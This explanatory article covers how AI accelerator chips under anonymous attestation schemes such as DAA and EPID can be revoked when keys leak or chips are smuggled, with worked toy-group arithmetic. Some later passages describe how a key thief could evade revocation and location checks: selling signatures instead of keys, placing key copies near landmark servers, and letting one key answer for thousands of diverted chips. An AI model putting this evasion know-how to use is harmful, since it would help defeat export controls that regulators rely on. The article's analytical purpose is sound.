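# Revoking compromised or diverted AI chips under anonymous attestation

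## Why an anonymous chip is hard to exclude

Remote attestation lets a computing device give a distant party evidence about itself. The device produces an attestation report, a statement about its identity, software or state, and signs it with a cryptographic key held inside the hardware. A verifier then checks the report. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334* (2023) defines the roles in remote attestation for internet protocols and gives the example of a bank whose systems transact with a machine only if it is known to be in a good state.

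AI governance researchers propose using attestation on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, so that regulators could check where exported chips are and what they are running. Any such scheme needs revocation, a way to exclude a chip that should no longer pass. If each chip signs under its own name, a verifier can exclude one by rejecting signatures made under that name. This doesn't work under anonymous attestation, because the signature proves that some genuine chip signed without showing which one. Cryptographers have spent about two decades working on other methods.

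### Signed reports and ordinary revocation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but not produce them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI chip would use such a pair. The chip generates both keys, ideally in a separate security module, and shares the public key before any measurements are taken. It then records measurements of itself, such as which firmware it has loaded, and the module signs them with the private key. A verifier with the public key can confirm that the measurements came from that chip.

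In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. All of this depends on the private key staying in the chip, so manufacturers build keys into the silicon. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for instance, relies on keys fused onto the chip at manufacture, according to a RAND study summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

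The verifier also needs evidence that a public key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer provides this evidence by issuing a certificate, a short document that contains the public key and the manufacturer's signature. A certificate that covers only one chip's key is an identifying certificate, because it links everything that chip signs.

Ordinary revocation identifies a certificate by its serial number. The certificate authority periodically publishes a signed, time-stamped list of revoked serial numbers in a public repository. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the list's format and defines it in these terms, and CAcert's *Glossary* reproduces the definition. The verifier checks the certificate's serial number against the list and rejects the report if it finds a match,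 without any involvement from the chip.

Looking up a chip on a revocation list works because the chip presents the same certificate every time, but this also lets anyone who receives several of its reports tell that they came from the same chip. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) therefore describes privacy and list-based revocation as inherently in conflict.

### One public key for many chips

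The crudest way to make chips anonymous is to put the same private key in every one. Their signatures then look alike, but one hacked device can undermine the mechanism for all the others, as *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) points out. WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites, allows manufacturers of login devices to share an attestation key in this way. Ackermann, in *Attestation privacy advice creates large scale security risks*, objected that a manufacturer with ten million devices in circulation would have to mark all ten million as revoked after a single leak. Sharing each key among fewer devices limits the damage but makes each device less anonymous.

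A group signature avoids the shared secret. Every chip has its own private key, yet one group public key verifies the signatures of all of them. Two schemes of this family matter most for hardware. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) dates from 2004 and serves security chips called trusted platform modules. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is Intel's extension of DAA, with more ways to revoke. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, assign the work to four parties:

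- The issuer, usually the manufacturer, admits chips to the group and certifies their secrets. The exchange in which a chip obtains its credential is its enrolment.
- The chip signs reports with its own private key.
- The verifier checks each signature against the group public key.
- The revocation manager decides which chips to exclude and keeps the lists. The issuer may fill this role too.

The issuer knows which chip received which credential, so something must prevent it from recognising that credential later. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the chip randomises its credential before each use, and neither the issuer nor the verifier can match the result to the original, even if they collude. The group must also be large, since a verifier who sees a signature from a group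 of three knows it came from one of those three chips.

Instead of a name, the verifier receives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Brickell and Li's slides, *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, mention a government identity card that proves only what the occasion requires, such as the holder's age. In a group signature, the statement is roughly that the signer holds a secret that the issuer has certified.

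Two signatures are unlinkable if nobody can tell whether the same chip made both. Unlinkability asks for more than a missing name: a chip that always signed under one pseudonym would be nameless and still easy to follow. Brickell and Li turn the requirement into a game. An adversary, who may even play the part of the issuer, picks two chips and a message. A challenger secretly chooses a random bit b, has the corresponding chip sign, and hands over the signature. The adversary may request other signatures from both chips before guessing a bit b′. The scheme is anonymous if, for every adversary with realistic computing power, the advantage

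|Pr[b = b′] − 1/2|

is negligible, meaning that the adversary does hardly better than a coin toss. The rules forbid the adversary to extract the private key of either chip, or to put a signature from either on the revocation list that the challenger uses. The definition therefore guarantees anonymity to unrevoked chips only, and that exception leaves room for revocation.

Birkholz and colleagues write that the anonymity of DAA "makes revocation difficult". An anonymous signature contains no serial number, and the credential behind it looks new each time. Only the group public key stays the same, and revoking that key excludes every chip in the group. A verifier who could recognize one chip's signatures in order to reject them could also track that chip.

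Many group signature schemes avoid the difficulty by letting an authority open a signature, that is, identify its signer. Brickell and Li rejected this for EPID because the authority could then trace any signature at any time without the user's knowledge. Jeudy and Sanders also see a practical drawback, since a service must depend on the authority each time it wants to exclude an abusive user. The service has only the user's anonymous signature, and it could not hold the opening power itself without destroying everyone's privacy.

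### Compromised chips and diverted chips

A regulator may want to exclude a chip for either of two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A chip is compromised when someone has obtained its signing key. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign reports as a genuine chip, from any machine, and put anything in them. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the owner can get around location checks by loading the key onto a second device, which answers the landmark servers from a different place. They also warn that the makers of today's secure hardware did not design it to withstand its own operators, who have physical access to the chip for as long as they like.

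A diverted chip has gone to a place or a user that export rules forbid, but its key is still secure. Its signatures are genuine, and its reports can be entirely true even if it was smuggled. Nvidia's attestation service, as *5G CATS* (2026) notes, covers the state of the firmware and the confidential-computing mode but not physical location. Brickell and Li, who designed EPID, saw no need to revoke a platform's key if the platform changes hands or is stolen, "as it is a valid platform". Export control would therefore use anonymous revocation in a case that they had excluded.

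Every method of revocation needs some information tied to the chip, and the information available differs between compromised and diverted chips. For a compromised chip, the most convenient information is the private key, which the revocation manager obtains if the attacker publishes it, but a careful attacker will keep it secret. Brickell and Li give the example of someone who uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a content-protection key from a server, then builds only the content-protection key into a program for copying films. Investigators who find the program can extract that key and trace it to the signature the attacker used to request it. They then have a signature from the compromised chip, though not its private key or its name, and if the attacker leaves no such evidence, they don't have the signature either.

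A diverted chip's key stays inside the chip, and under EPID even the issuer never knew it. A regulator typically has only a serial number from an invoice, an export filing or an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) show in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that serial numbers can be unreliable evidence. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers by having the powered-on chip attest cryptographically. Under anonymous attestation, that test would show that the machine contains a genuine chip, but not that it is the chip on the invoice.

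A regulator might occasionally hold a signature from a diverted chip, for example after a location check whose timing could not rule out a forbidden country. Often it will have no information, because nobody has noticed that the chip is missing. A serial number helps against anonymous signatures only if somebody recorded a link between the number and the chip's secret at enrolment.

### The interests on each side

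Chip owners have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer anonymity. O'Gara and colleagues report that companies may fear for their trade secrets, that data shared with a government agency may leak, and that information about government and military computing is even more sensitive. Even if each identified report contained little, a series of them would show how many accelerators an owner has and when they move. If a state hosts foreign-made chips, the same records could give another party an inventory of its national computing capacity. The verifier may not be benign either. *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026) considers one that uses attestation coercively to extract sensitive data.

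An anonymous signature addresses only part of this concern. Birkholz and colleagues also require that the report's content not single out the chip, and a precise location or an unusual software configuration could easily single it out.

Avellar and Grunewald observe that regulators want to exclude diverted chips because they cannot easily track or reclaim them by other means. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable location reports could allow the authorities to deactivate chips in forbidden countries, which might let manufacturers keep selling to third countries that would otherwise face tighter controls. Unlinkable reports make chips harder to track, even before anyone tries to revoke one, because a regulator cannot tell whether a hundred valid reports come from a hundred chips or from one. Revoking a chip does not stop it from computing, and it hurts the owner only where a service, a licence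 or an update depends on a valid report.

AI accelerators currently attest with identifying certificates. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that returns the status of "device identity certificates", and O'Gara and colleagues assume a registry of public keys that a verifier can compare with ownership records. Anonymous attestation remains a design option for AI chips, although Brickell and Li listed graphics chips among the devices that might use EPID. Evidence on how revocation works under anonymity therefore comes mostly from processors, security chips and the cryptographic literature. That evidence is partly practical, since EPID is in billions of chips, according to Jeudy and Sanders. Standardisation for general internet use has gone less well, and the draft by Birkholz and colleagues expired in September 2026.

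### Three approaches to revocation

Jeudy and Sanders sort the known methods for anonymous systems into three broad approaches.

The bluntest method is to re-key the whole system. The issuer revokes all the keys, which invalidates every credential issued so far, and each chip in good standing has to obtain a new one. This works in any anonymous system, provided that the issuer can recognise the unwanted chip when it applies for a new credential. Jeudy and Sanders, who liken this to a reboot, think it may be justified after a major breach, such as a leak of the authority's own secret keys, but consider it far too cumbersome for routine use.

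Another approach gives verifiers a tracing token for each revoked chip. The verifier tests every incoming signature against every token and rejects any that match, while the chips do no extra work. This weakens privacy because a verifier can use a token to identify all of a chip's signatures, including those from before its revocation. Designers can restrict a token to a fixed period, but signatures within that period remain traceable, and the authority that makes the tokens can still secretly trace any chip.

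The remaining approach requires signers to prove that they are still valid. Each signature includes a zero-knowledge proof that the chip is in the set of allowed members, or that it is not among the revoked. Authorities often publish an accumulator, a short value that represents the whole set, but maintaining it usually requires central records that an ordinary verifier does not have. EPID works without these records. Its revocation list contains parts of unwanted signatures, and every chip that signs must prove that it produced none of them, so a verifier needs only one bad signature to exclude the chip that made it. Under later versions of the security model, verifiers can also keep separate lists without coordinating.

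## How a chip signs without naming itself

The tag, a pair of values, is the part of an EPID signature that can go on a revocation list. Every chip holds a member secret, a large random number f. When it signs, it takes a base B, computes K = B^f, and includes B and K as the tag. The rest of the signature proves that the issuer has certified this f. Brickell and Li's 2010 version of EPID is compact enough to follow from start to finish, and EPID's revocation methods all work on its tag.

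### The tag in small numbers

The arithmetic takes place in a cyclic group, a finite set whose elements are all powers of a single one. The powers of 2 modulo 23 (the remainders after division by 23) form a small example:

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

After eleven steps the sequence starts again. The group therefore has order 11, and adding 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result. Suppose chip X has f = 3 and chip Y has f = 5. With base 2, X computes 2^3 = 8, and Y computes 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. With base 3, the same secrets give 4 and 13.

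| | K with base 2 | K with base 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip X (f = 3) | 8 | 4 |
| Chip Y (f = 5) | 9 | 13 |

In a group this small, anyone can find f by trying all eleven exponents. A real group has an order of around 2^256, and there is no known method for ordinary computers to recover the exponent (the discrete logarithm problem) in a feasible time.

### Setup and enrolment

The issuer chooses groups G₁ and G₂ of the same prime order p, together with a pairing. A pairing is a map e that combines an element of each group into an element of a "target" group, so that e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab). A verifier can use the pairing to check how hidden exponents are related. The issuer also chooses a separate group G₃ of order p for the tags. It then picks a secret issuing key γ and computes w = g₂^γ, where g₂ is a fixed element of G₂. The group public key consists of w, g₂, fixed elements g₁, h₁ and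 h₂ of G₁, and the descriptions of the groups.

Enrolment takes four steps:

1. The chip chooses f and a random number y′ and sends the issuer C = h₁^f · h₂^y′.
2. The chip proves in zero knowledge that it knows an f and a y′ that give C.
3. The issuer chooses random numbers x and y″, computes A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x+γ)), and sends back A, x and y″.
4. The chip sets y = y′ + y″ and checks that e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂).

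The issuer never learns f. Even unlimited computing power would not let it recover f from C, because for every possible f, exactly one y′ would have produced the same C. The values (A, x, y) are the chip's certificate on f. Computing A requires γ, but anyone can use the pairing and the public w to check that A raised to the power x + γ equals g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y.

The security proof holds only if the issuer runs step 2 with one chip at a time. Brickell and Li mention ways around this that are somewhat less efficient. DAA has a similar restriction, and *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) suggests that its issuer enrol chips in batches of perhaps 20 to 30. A manufacturer that enrols millions of chips would have to plan for this restriction.

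### Signing

The issuer knows A and x, so a signature must not reveal either. To sign a report m, the chip proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a fresh random base B in G₃ and computes K = B^f.
2. It picks a random number a and blinds its certificate as T = A · h₂^a. T is equally likely to be any element of G₁, so nobody can match it to A.
3. It sets b = y + ax and proves in zero knowledge that it knows x, f, a and b satisfying both of these equations:

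K = B^f

e(T, g₂)^(−x) · e(h₁, g₂)^f · e(h₂, g₂)^b · e(h₂, w)^a = e(T, w) / e(g₁, g₂)

The longer equation is the enrolment check with T · h₂^(−a) substituted for A and the terms rearranged. Because f appears in both equations, the exponent in the tag must be the certified one. Without that link, a thief with an extracted key could use a different exponent in every tag and escape revocation.

The proof extends a protocol by Schnorr, shown here in the toy group. Chip X must show that it knows the exponent f for which B^f = K in the tag (B, K) = (2, 8). It picks a random number r = 7 and commits to it by sending R = 2^7 = 13. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say c = 4. The chip answers with s = r + c·f = 7 + 12 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The verifier computes B^s · K^(−c) = 2^8 · 8^(−4) and gets 13, which matches R.

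A cheat who doesn't know f could prepare for one challenge by choosing c and s first and then computing a matching R. Anyone could fabricate a completed exchange this way, so it reveals nothing about f. In a real exchange, however, the prover has to send R before seeing c. Someone able to answer two different challenges for the same R could compute f from the answers, so a prover who can reliably answer must know f. When a secret appears in several equations, as f does in EPID, the chip uses the same r and s in all of them, which forces the exponents to be equal. Camenisch gives the general construction.

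A signature has to work without a live verifier, so the chip derives the challenge itself. It hashes the group public key, B, K, T, its commitments and the report m to get c. It cannot choose a convenient challenge because it cannot predict the hash. Any change to the report changes c, and the answers then fail verification, so the proof serves as a signature on that report. The signature consists of B, K, T, c and four answers, one for each hidden number. The chip also appends a non-revocation proof for each entry on the signature revocation list.

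### Verification

The verifier first checks that B and K belong to G₃, that T belongs to G₁ and that the answers are in range. It then recomputes the commitments from the answers, as in the toy example, and hashes them with the other inputs. If the result differs from c, the signature is invalid. Otherwise, some enrolled chip's key made the signature, and the verifier tests K against each secret on the private-key revocation list and checks the non-revocation proofs. If either check fails, the signature counts as revoked.

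Brickell and Li define unforgeability to account for revocation. Their adversary may enrol chips and extract keys from others, but every key it holds must be revoked, through either the secret or a signature. The adversary wins if it still produces a valid signature on a new message. The security proof treats the hash as a random function and relies on the q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, under which someone given g₂^γ and g₁^γ, g₁^(γ²), …, g₁^(γ^q) cannot feasibly find any pair (g₁^(1/(γ+x)), x). Such a pair has the same form as the core of a certificate, and the proof shows that stolen certificates do not help anyone make a new one.

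All of this depends on γ staying secret. Anyone who obtained it could enrol chips that do not exist, and a verifier could not distinguish their signatures from those of real chips.

### Why a verifier cannot link two tags

Suppose a verifier has tags (B₁, K₁) and (B₂, K₂) and wants to know whether the same chip made both. Both bases belong to one cyclic group, so B₂ = B₁^r for some unknown r. If one chip with secret f made both tags, then K₁ = B₁^f and K₂ = B₁^(rf). The verifier holds B₁, B₁^r and B₁^f, and must decide whether K₂ is B₁^(rf) or an unrelated element. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is that no feasible method does this noticeably better than guessing.

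The toy group is too small for the assumption to hold. A verifier who sees (2, 8) and (3, 4) can look up both exponents, find 3 each time, and conclude that chip X made both tags.

If a pairing could combine two elements of G₃, the verifier could tell whether two tags share an exponent by checking whether e(B₁, K₂) equals e(K₁, B₂). Brickell and Li therefore put the tags in a group where the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard.

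Unlinkability can also fail through the chip's interface. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, showed that under version 2.0 of the trusted platform module standard, a host computer could submit any element g and work out g^f from the module's replies. Malware on the host could therefore take the base from an old signature, obtain the matching K, and check whether this module had signed. For chip X, submitting 3 would yield 4, revealing that X made the signature with tag (3, 4). Repeated queries also make f easier to find, and the paper estimates that they reduce the security of a common 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85. (A security level of n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations.) When the paper appeared, some of its corrections were already being incorporated into the standard.

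Revocation is possible because the chip's secret f never changes. Each signature uses a new base B and so has a new tag K, but K = B^f always holds, so anyone who has f can recognise every signature the chip makes. Someone who has only one old tag can't do that, but can require every signer to prove that its own secret did not produce that tag.

### DAA's named base

DAA signatures contain a tag of the same kind, K, but the verifier can choose how its base is generated. Camenisch explains that the module either picks a random base or derives one by hashing the verifier's name. A base derived from the name is the same every time, so K is also the same and serves as the module's pseudonym with that verifier.

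Suppose a bank's name hashes to 2, and chip X always appears there as 8. If 8 appears suspiciously often, the bank can block it without knowing f or which chip it is. But the bank can also link all of chip X's signatures on that base, which reduces the chip's anonymity.

At a shop whose name hashes to 3, chip X appears as 4. With groups of realistic size, the bank and the shop cannot match their records even if they cooperate. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) points out that one verifier also cannot tell another which key to reject, since the key looks different on the other base. The paper adds that privacy advocates disliked the named base because it let a verifier link transactions.

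A server may want to link requests, for example to give each device only one content-protection key. Brickell and Li (2009) note in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that if requests are unlinkable, an attacker with one extracted secret can collect many keys, and the others still work if one is discovered. A named base lets the server recognize repeated requests made with the same secret, so the 2009 article offers both kinds of base. The 2010 paper leaves out the named base as a feature mainly for trusted platform modules, though Brickell and Li say they could easily restore it.

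The name can also change over time. Camenisch suggests using a different name for each verifier and each day, and describes a range from full identification to full anonymity depending on how often the name changes. If a regulator of AI chips used a new base each month, it could count the distinct chips that reported that month, which it cannot do with random bases. It could also block a chip by its K, but only until the end of the month, because the chip's K would then change.

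### From DAA to EPID

Before DAA, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies trusted platform modules, relied on a trusted intermediary called a "privacy certification authority". It recognised each module by its permanent key and certified a temporary key for the module to use with verifiers. Camenisch lists as drawbacks that the authority had to take part in every transaction and could identify a module by comparing records with the verifier.

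Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it in version 1.2 of its specification. The scheme used RSA-type arithmetic, which needs very large numbers, so the designers moved part of the work from the small security chip to the host computer. Anonymity depends on an honest host, because the host could attach an identifier to the chip's messages. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen later analysed the protocol with an automated tool, found a privacy flaw that a passive observer could exploit, and repaired it.

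The first EPID scheme, from 2007, kept the RSA arithmetic and added revocation by signature. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) moved DAA to pairings on elliptic curves, and the 2010 paper did the same for EPID. Version 2.0 of the module specification also switched to elliptic curves. ISO included anonymous signatures of this family in the standard ISO/IEC 20008-2, and the FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for logging in to websites, specified a version of DAA.

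### Signature sizes and the strength of the curves

Pairings made the signatures much shorter. The sizes below come from the 2010 paper and exclude the non-revocation proofs, which lengthen an EPID signature with each entry on the revocation list.

| Scheme | Security level claimed in 2010 | Private key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPID with RSA arithmetic (2007) | about 100 bits | 670 bytes | 2,800 bytes |
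| DAA with pairings (2008) | 80 bits | 213 bytes | 512 bytes |
| EPID with pairings (2010), smaller curve | 80 bits | 86 bytes | 171 bytes |
| EPID with pairings (2010), larger curve | 128 bits | 129 bytes | 257 bytes |

Brickell and Li stress the short private key because hardware has little secure storage. Signing also takes a moderate amount of computation. If the chip computes some values in advance, signing takes four exponentiations and no pairing, while verification takes three exponentiations and one pairing.

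The larger curve no longer provides 128-bit security. It belongs to the Barreto–Naehrig family, and in 2016 Kim and Barbulescu published a faster way to compute discrete logarithms in the target groups of such curves. *Updating key size estimations for pairings* (Barbulescu and Duquesne, 2017) recalculated the sizes needed. Based on that work, *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby, 2025), a draft for internet standards, reports that 256-bit curves of this family provide roughly 100 bits of security and that 128-bit security requires a curve of about 461 bits. An attack on the old curve would thus take some 270 million times less work than a 128-bit rating implies, though 2^100 operations is still far beyond practical reach. The standards of ISO, the Trusted Computing Group and the FIDO Alliance all include 256-bit curves from this family, and Intel's cryptographic library supports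 one.

In the 2010 design, the weakness threatens the issuing key more than anonymity. Anyone can compute e(g₁, w), which equals e(g₁, g₂)^γ, so an attacker who solves one discrete logarithm in the target group can recover the issuing key γ and enrol chips that don't exist. Anonymity is less exposed because the tags are in G₃, a group outside the pairing.

Stronger curves need not make signatures much longer. An EPID signature contains three group elements and five ordinary numbers, which take about 460 bytes on the 462-bit curve that Sakemi and colleagues recommend as the cautious choice. They also recommend a more efficient 381-bit curve from another family, with an estimated 126 bits of security. On that curve the ordinary numbers stay at 255 bits, and a signature would take about 300 bytes, even with the tags on the same curve.

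A large quantum computer would be a more serious problem, because it could solve the discrete logarithm problem itself. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* (El Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues) proposes a replacement based on lattice problems, for which no efficient quantum attack is known. Its tags have a similar structure, with a small random error added to the product of the base and the secret. Switching later would not protect signatures that chips had already made with elliptic curves. Anyone who had stored those signatures could, with a quantum computer, compute f from each tag and sort them by chip.

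## Revoking a chip by its extracted key

Anyone who knows a chip's member secret f can recognise everything the chip signs, because K = B^f in every tag. The private-key revocation list therefore contains the secrets of chips whose keys have leaked, and verifiers reject every signature made with one of them. DAA already had such a list, and EPID kept it. The list adds no work for the chips and needs no new cryptography, but someone has to obtain the leaked key first, which a competent thief would try to prevent.

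### From a leaked key to a rejected report

A complete EPID private key consists of the secret f and the issuer's certificate on it, (A, x, y). In Brickell and Li's scheme, when someone gives the revocation manager a key, the manager first checks that it is real, using the same pairing equation that the chip checked at enrolment. Without the issuing key, nobody can feasibly make up values that satisfy the equation. An invented f would not harm honest chips, since the chance that it belongs to one of them is negligible, but verifiers would waste time checking every signature against it. If the equation holds, the manager adds f to the revocation list and sends the list to the verifiers.

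A verifier that receives a signature with the tag (B, K) first checks that the signature is valid. It then computes B^f′ for each listed secret f′ and rejects the signature if any result equals K.

In the toy group modulo 23, suppose that chip X's secret, f = 3, has leaked and is the only entry on the list. Chip Y still has its secret, f = 5. The verifier raises each base it receives to the power 3:

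| Tag received (B, K) | Made by | B^3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | Chip X | 8 | Rejected |
| (4, 18) | Chip X | 18 | Rejected |
| (3, 13) | Chip Y | 4 | Accepted |
| (4, 12) | Chip Y | 18 | Accepted |

Chip X fails on every base, so switching to a fresh base doesn't help it. Chip Y always passes because, in a group of prime order, two different secrets never give the same K on the same base (unless the base is 1). Checking against the list therefore can't reject a chip whose secret isn't on it.

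The chips never receive the list, so its length doesn't affect signing time. The verifier performs one exponentiation per entry, in addition to checking the signature itself. If an exponentiation takes a tenth of a millisecond, a list of ten thousand keys adds a second to every check. Camenisch, in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, expected such lists to be short and pointed out that verifiers can test entries in batches. With a named base, the verifier can compute B^f′ once for each entry and then look up each incoming K in a table, whereas with random bases it must recompute these values for every signature.

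Camenisch also argued that the list needs no certification, because anyone who sees a complete leaked key can check it against the issuer's public key. Verifiers then wouldn't have to trust a revocation manager. However, anyone who read a list of complete keys could sign with them and deceive any verifier whose copy is out of date. The list in Brickell and Li's construction contains only f. Nobody can sign with f without the certificate, but verifiers have to trust the manager that the entry is genuine.

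Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of the documentation for its EPID software kit, makes the issuer responsible for maintaining the list of revoked keys. Verifiers should download the list periodically and compare version numbers. Until a verifier gets the updated list, it goes on accepting reports signed with the extracted key. The check against this list comes before the one against the signature revocation list. Entries on the signature list slow down every chip in the group, so if the issuer later learns the key of a chip it has already blocked by signature, it deletes that entry and adds the key to the key list instead.

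### Old signatures become traceable

The test also works on signatures that the chip made years earlier. A verifier that has stored its tags can recheck them each time a new secret appears on the list. Checking a million stored reports takes a million exponentiations, or less than two minutes at the speed assumed above. The signature revocation list doesn't allow these later checks, as Brickell and Li note, because each signature contains proofs about the list that was current when the chip signed.

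This would help a regulator of AI chips after a forgery came to light. The regulator could find every past report signed with the stolen key and remove those reports from its count of chips. But it could not separate the forged reports from the honest ones that the real chip signed before or after the theft, because both come from the same f. Unless investigators can establish when the key leaked, the regulator would have to distrust everything ever signed with it.

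The owner of a listed chip loses all anonymity, including for past reports. Brickell and Li write that they "intentionally design this feature to penalize the revoked platform". They argue that the issuer can't abuse it, since the issuer doesn't know any chip's secret and can list a chip only after an attacker has extracted and revealed its key. The penalty makes sense for an owner who broke into their own chip, but it is harder to justify when an intruder stole the key, because the owner's honest reports become linkable too. Every verifier gets the list, so any two that kept their records can now match the ones from that chip.

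Brickell and Li proved their 2007 scheme secure by comparing it with an idealised system in which revocation has no effect on old signatures. They acknowledge that revocation makes these signatures linkable in the actual protocol, but they left this out of the model for simplicity.

The 2010 paper also states that nobody can trace a platform that is not on the revocation list. That is true only while the secret stays inside the chip. A thief who has the key, or an agency that has recovered it and chosen not to report it, can run the revocation test on any signature they collect, without telling the owner or adding anything to a public list.

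### How the manager could obtain the key

By design, EPID does not reveal a chip's secret key f to the issuer at enrolment, and the hardware does not release it even to the chip's owner, so the manager cannot get the key from either. Jeudy and Sanders, whose 2026 scheme retains the private-key list for compatibility with earlier schemes, say it is "very unclear" how anyone would use the list in practice, because only the platform knows its secret key and so only the platform could revoke it. That is true of an uncompromised chip, but once a chip is compromised, the thief also knows the key, and the practical problem is how it gets from the thief to the manager.

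Revoking an extracted key is easiest when the attacker publishes it. Intel's documentation gives the example of a private key exposed online, which lets others impersonate the chip. Somebody then has to notice the key and report it to the issuer, who can confirm with one equation that it is genuine. This requires an attacker who gains more from publishing the key than from using it, such as someone who wants to embarrass the manufacturer or give away a tool for copying films.

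Security researchers are a more cooperative source, since they usually extract a key from their own machine and tell the manufacturer before they publish. But they can demonstrate a break without handing over the key. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (sgx.fail) describes extracting the master secret of a blockchain network, signing a message with a key derived from it as proof, and then disposing of the secret. To prove they had extracted an EPID key, researchers would have to sign a report that no genuine chip would make, because every genuine chip can produce a valid signature. Even if they give the manager f, the new revocation entry excludes only one laboratory machine, and every other chip of that model still has the flaw they used.

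Investigators can get the key by seizing a forger's equipment only if they know who the forger is, have legal power over the place where the equipment is kept, and find the key in a form they can read. A careful forger could keep it encrypted or inside a separate security module. Knowing which chip the key came from isn't enough to revoke it. Brickell and Li describe this problem for DAA, where the issuer knows the identity of each module it enrols but not the module's secret, so it can't revoke the key even if it later discovers that a particular module was compromised. Investigators who have the chip might get it to sign something, which would let the manager block the chip by its signature instead of by its key.

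The fourth possible source is an issuer that kept copies of the keys. Brickell and Li's 2009 article rules this out, because one of its privacy requirements is that the issuer has no database of members' private keys. But Intel's introduction to the EPID scheme describes an issuer that uses the issuing key to create each member's private key. Such an issuer could store each key with the chip's serial number, then revoke any chip by looking up its number. This is the only source that would also work for a diverted chip whose key was never extracted.

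The database would be dangerous, however, because any employee, intruder or government agency with access to it could trace every chip in the group and sign reports in the name of any of them. Manufacturers that want to be able to exclude a specific chip can instead obtain a revocation token at enrolment, which can be used to identify the chip's signatures but not to make them.

### Why a thief keeps quiet

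A stolen key is useful to an attacker only until it is added to the revocation list. Brickell and Li concede that the issuer can probably never revoke a key that an attacker extracts but never uses, though they add that an unused key does no damage. An attacker does harm by using the key while keeping it secret.

A thief who wants to earn money from a stolen key is safer selling signatures than copies of the key. Every buyer of a copy could resell it, leak it or lose it in a police search, and a single careless buyer would put the key on the private-key list and end the business for everybody. To sell a signature, the thief takes the text of a report from the customer, signs it and sends it back, so f never leaves the thief's machine. An investigator who poses as a customer gets a signature with a tag in it but not the key, so the purchase doesn't help add the key to the list.

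Location checks make this trade harder, because each extra millisecond of round-trip time means the chip could be up to about 100 kilometres farther from the landmark server. A signing service on another continent would answer too slowly. The forger therefore has to place a copy of the key near each landmark that the fake chips are supposed to be near, and each additional copy increases the chance that somebody might find one.

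Unlinkability makes a single extracted key very useful to a cheater. Suppose a company tells a regulator that 5,000 accelerators are in a permitted data centre but has sent them elsewhere. With one extracted key, a program in the permitted data centre could answer for all 5,000. The regulator would see 5,000 valid reports that it could not trace to a single key. If the chips used identifying certificates, the regulator would see the same certificate 5,000 times.

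Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) raised this problem in *How to Win the Clone Wars*. They imagined car sensors that report road conditions anonymously, and asked what would stop someone who captured one sensor from flooding the traffic service with false data. Existing group signatures and anonymous credentials did not prevent this. They wrote that it seemed "the ability to provide false data is a consequence of anonymity".

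### Making overuse visible

If verifiers could see that one key was signing too often, they would at least know that something was wrong. Camenisch explains that the older privacy certification authority could refuse a module that asked for too many certificates, but that DAA allows such a check only with a named base, which also links honest users' transactions.

His solution separates the counting from the service. The chip first signs on a named base and shows the result to a checker, which counts how often this K has appeared in the current period. If the number is acceptable, the checker issues a certificate that works once, with one verifier. To obtain the service, the chip later presents that certificate and signs with a random base. The checker can't connect the certificate it issued with the one the verifier sees, even if the checker and the verifier are the same organisation. It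 learns how often each chip requests a certificate, but not what the chip does afterwards. The design doesn't change the part of DAA that runs inside the security chip.

Another approach makes a cheat expose itself. Camenisch and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen that allows each device one anonymous report per period. It relies on a weakness of proofs like Schnorr's, in which the prover must never use the same random number twice. In the toy example, chip X picked r = 7, received the challenge c = 4 and answered s = r + c·f = 8 modulo 11. If it uses r = 7 again and the second challenge is 6, it has to answer 7 + 18 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. Anyone with both answers can subtract one from the other:

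8 − 3 = (4 − 6) · f modulo 11

The only solution is f = 3. The scheme by Damgård and his co-authors forces the device to derive r from the current time period, so two reports in one period reveal its secret f. If a thief ran two fake chips on one key and both reported in the same period, the verifier could recover that key and add it to a private-key list.

The drawback is the extra computation, since the device must also prove that it derived r correctly. Proving membership takes 57 + 68k exponentiations, where a cheating device succeeds with probability 2^(−k). To reduce that probability to about one in a million (k = 20), the device must perform 1,417 exponentiations, compared with four for a basic EPID signature.

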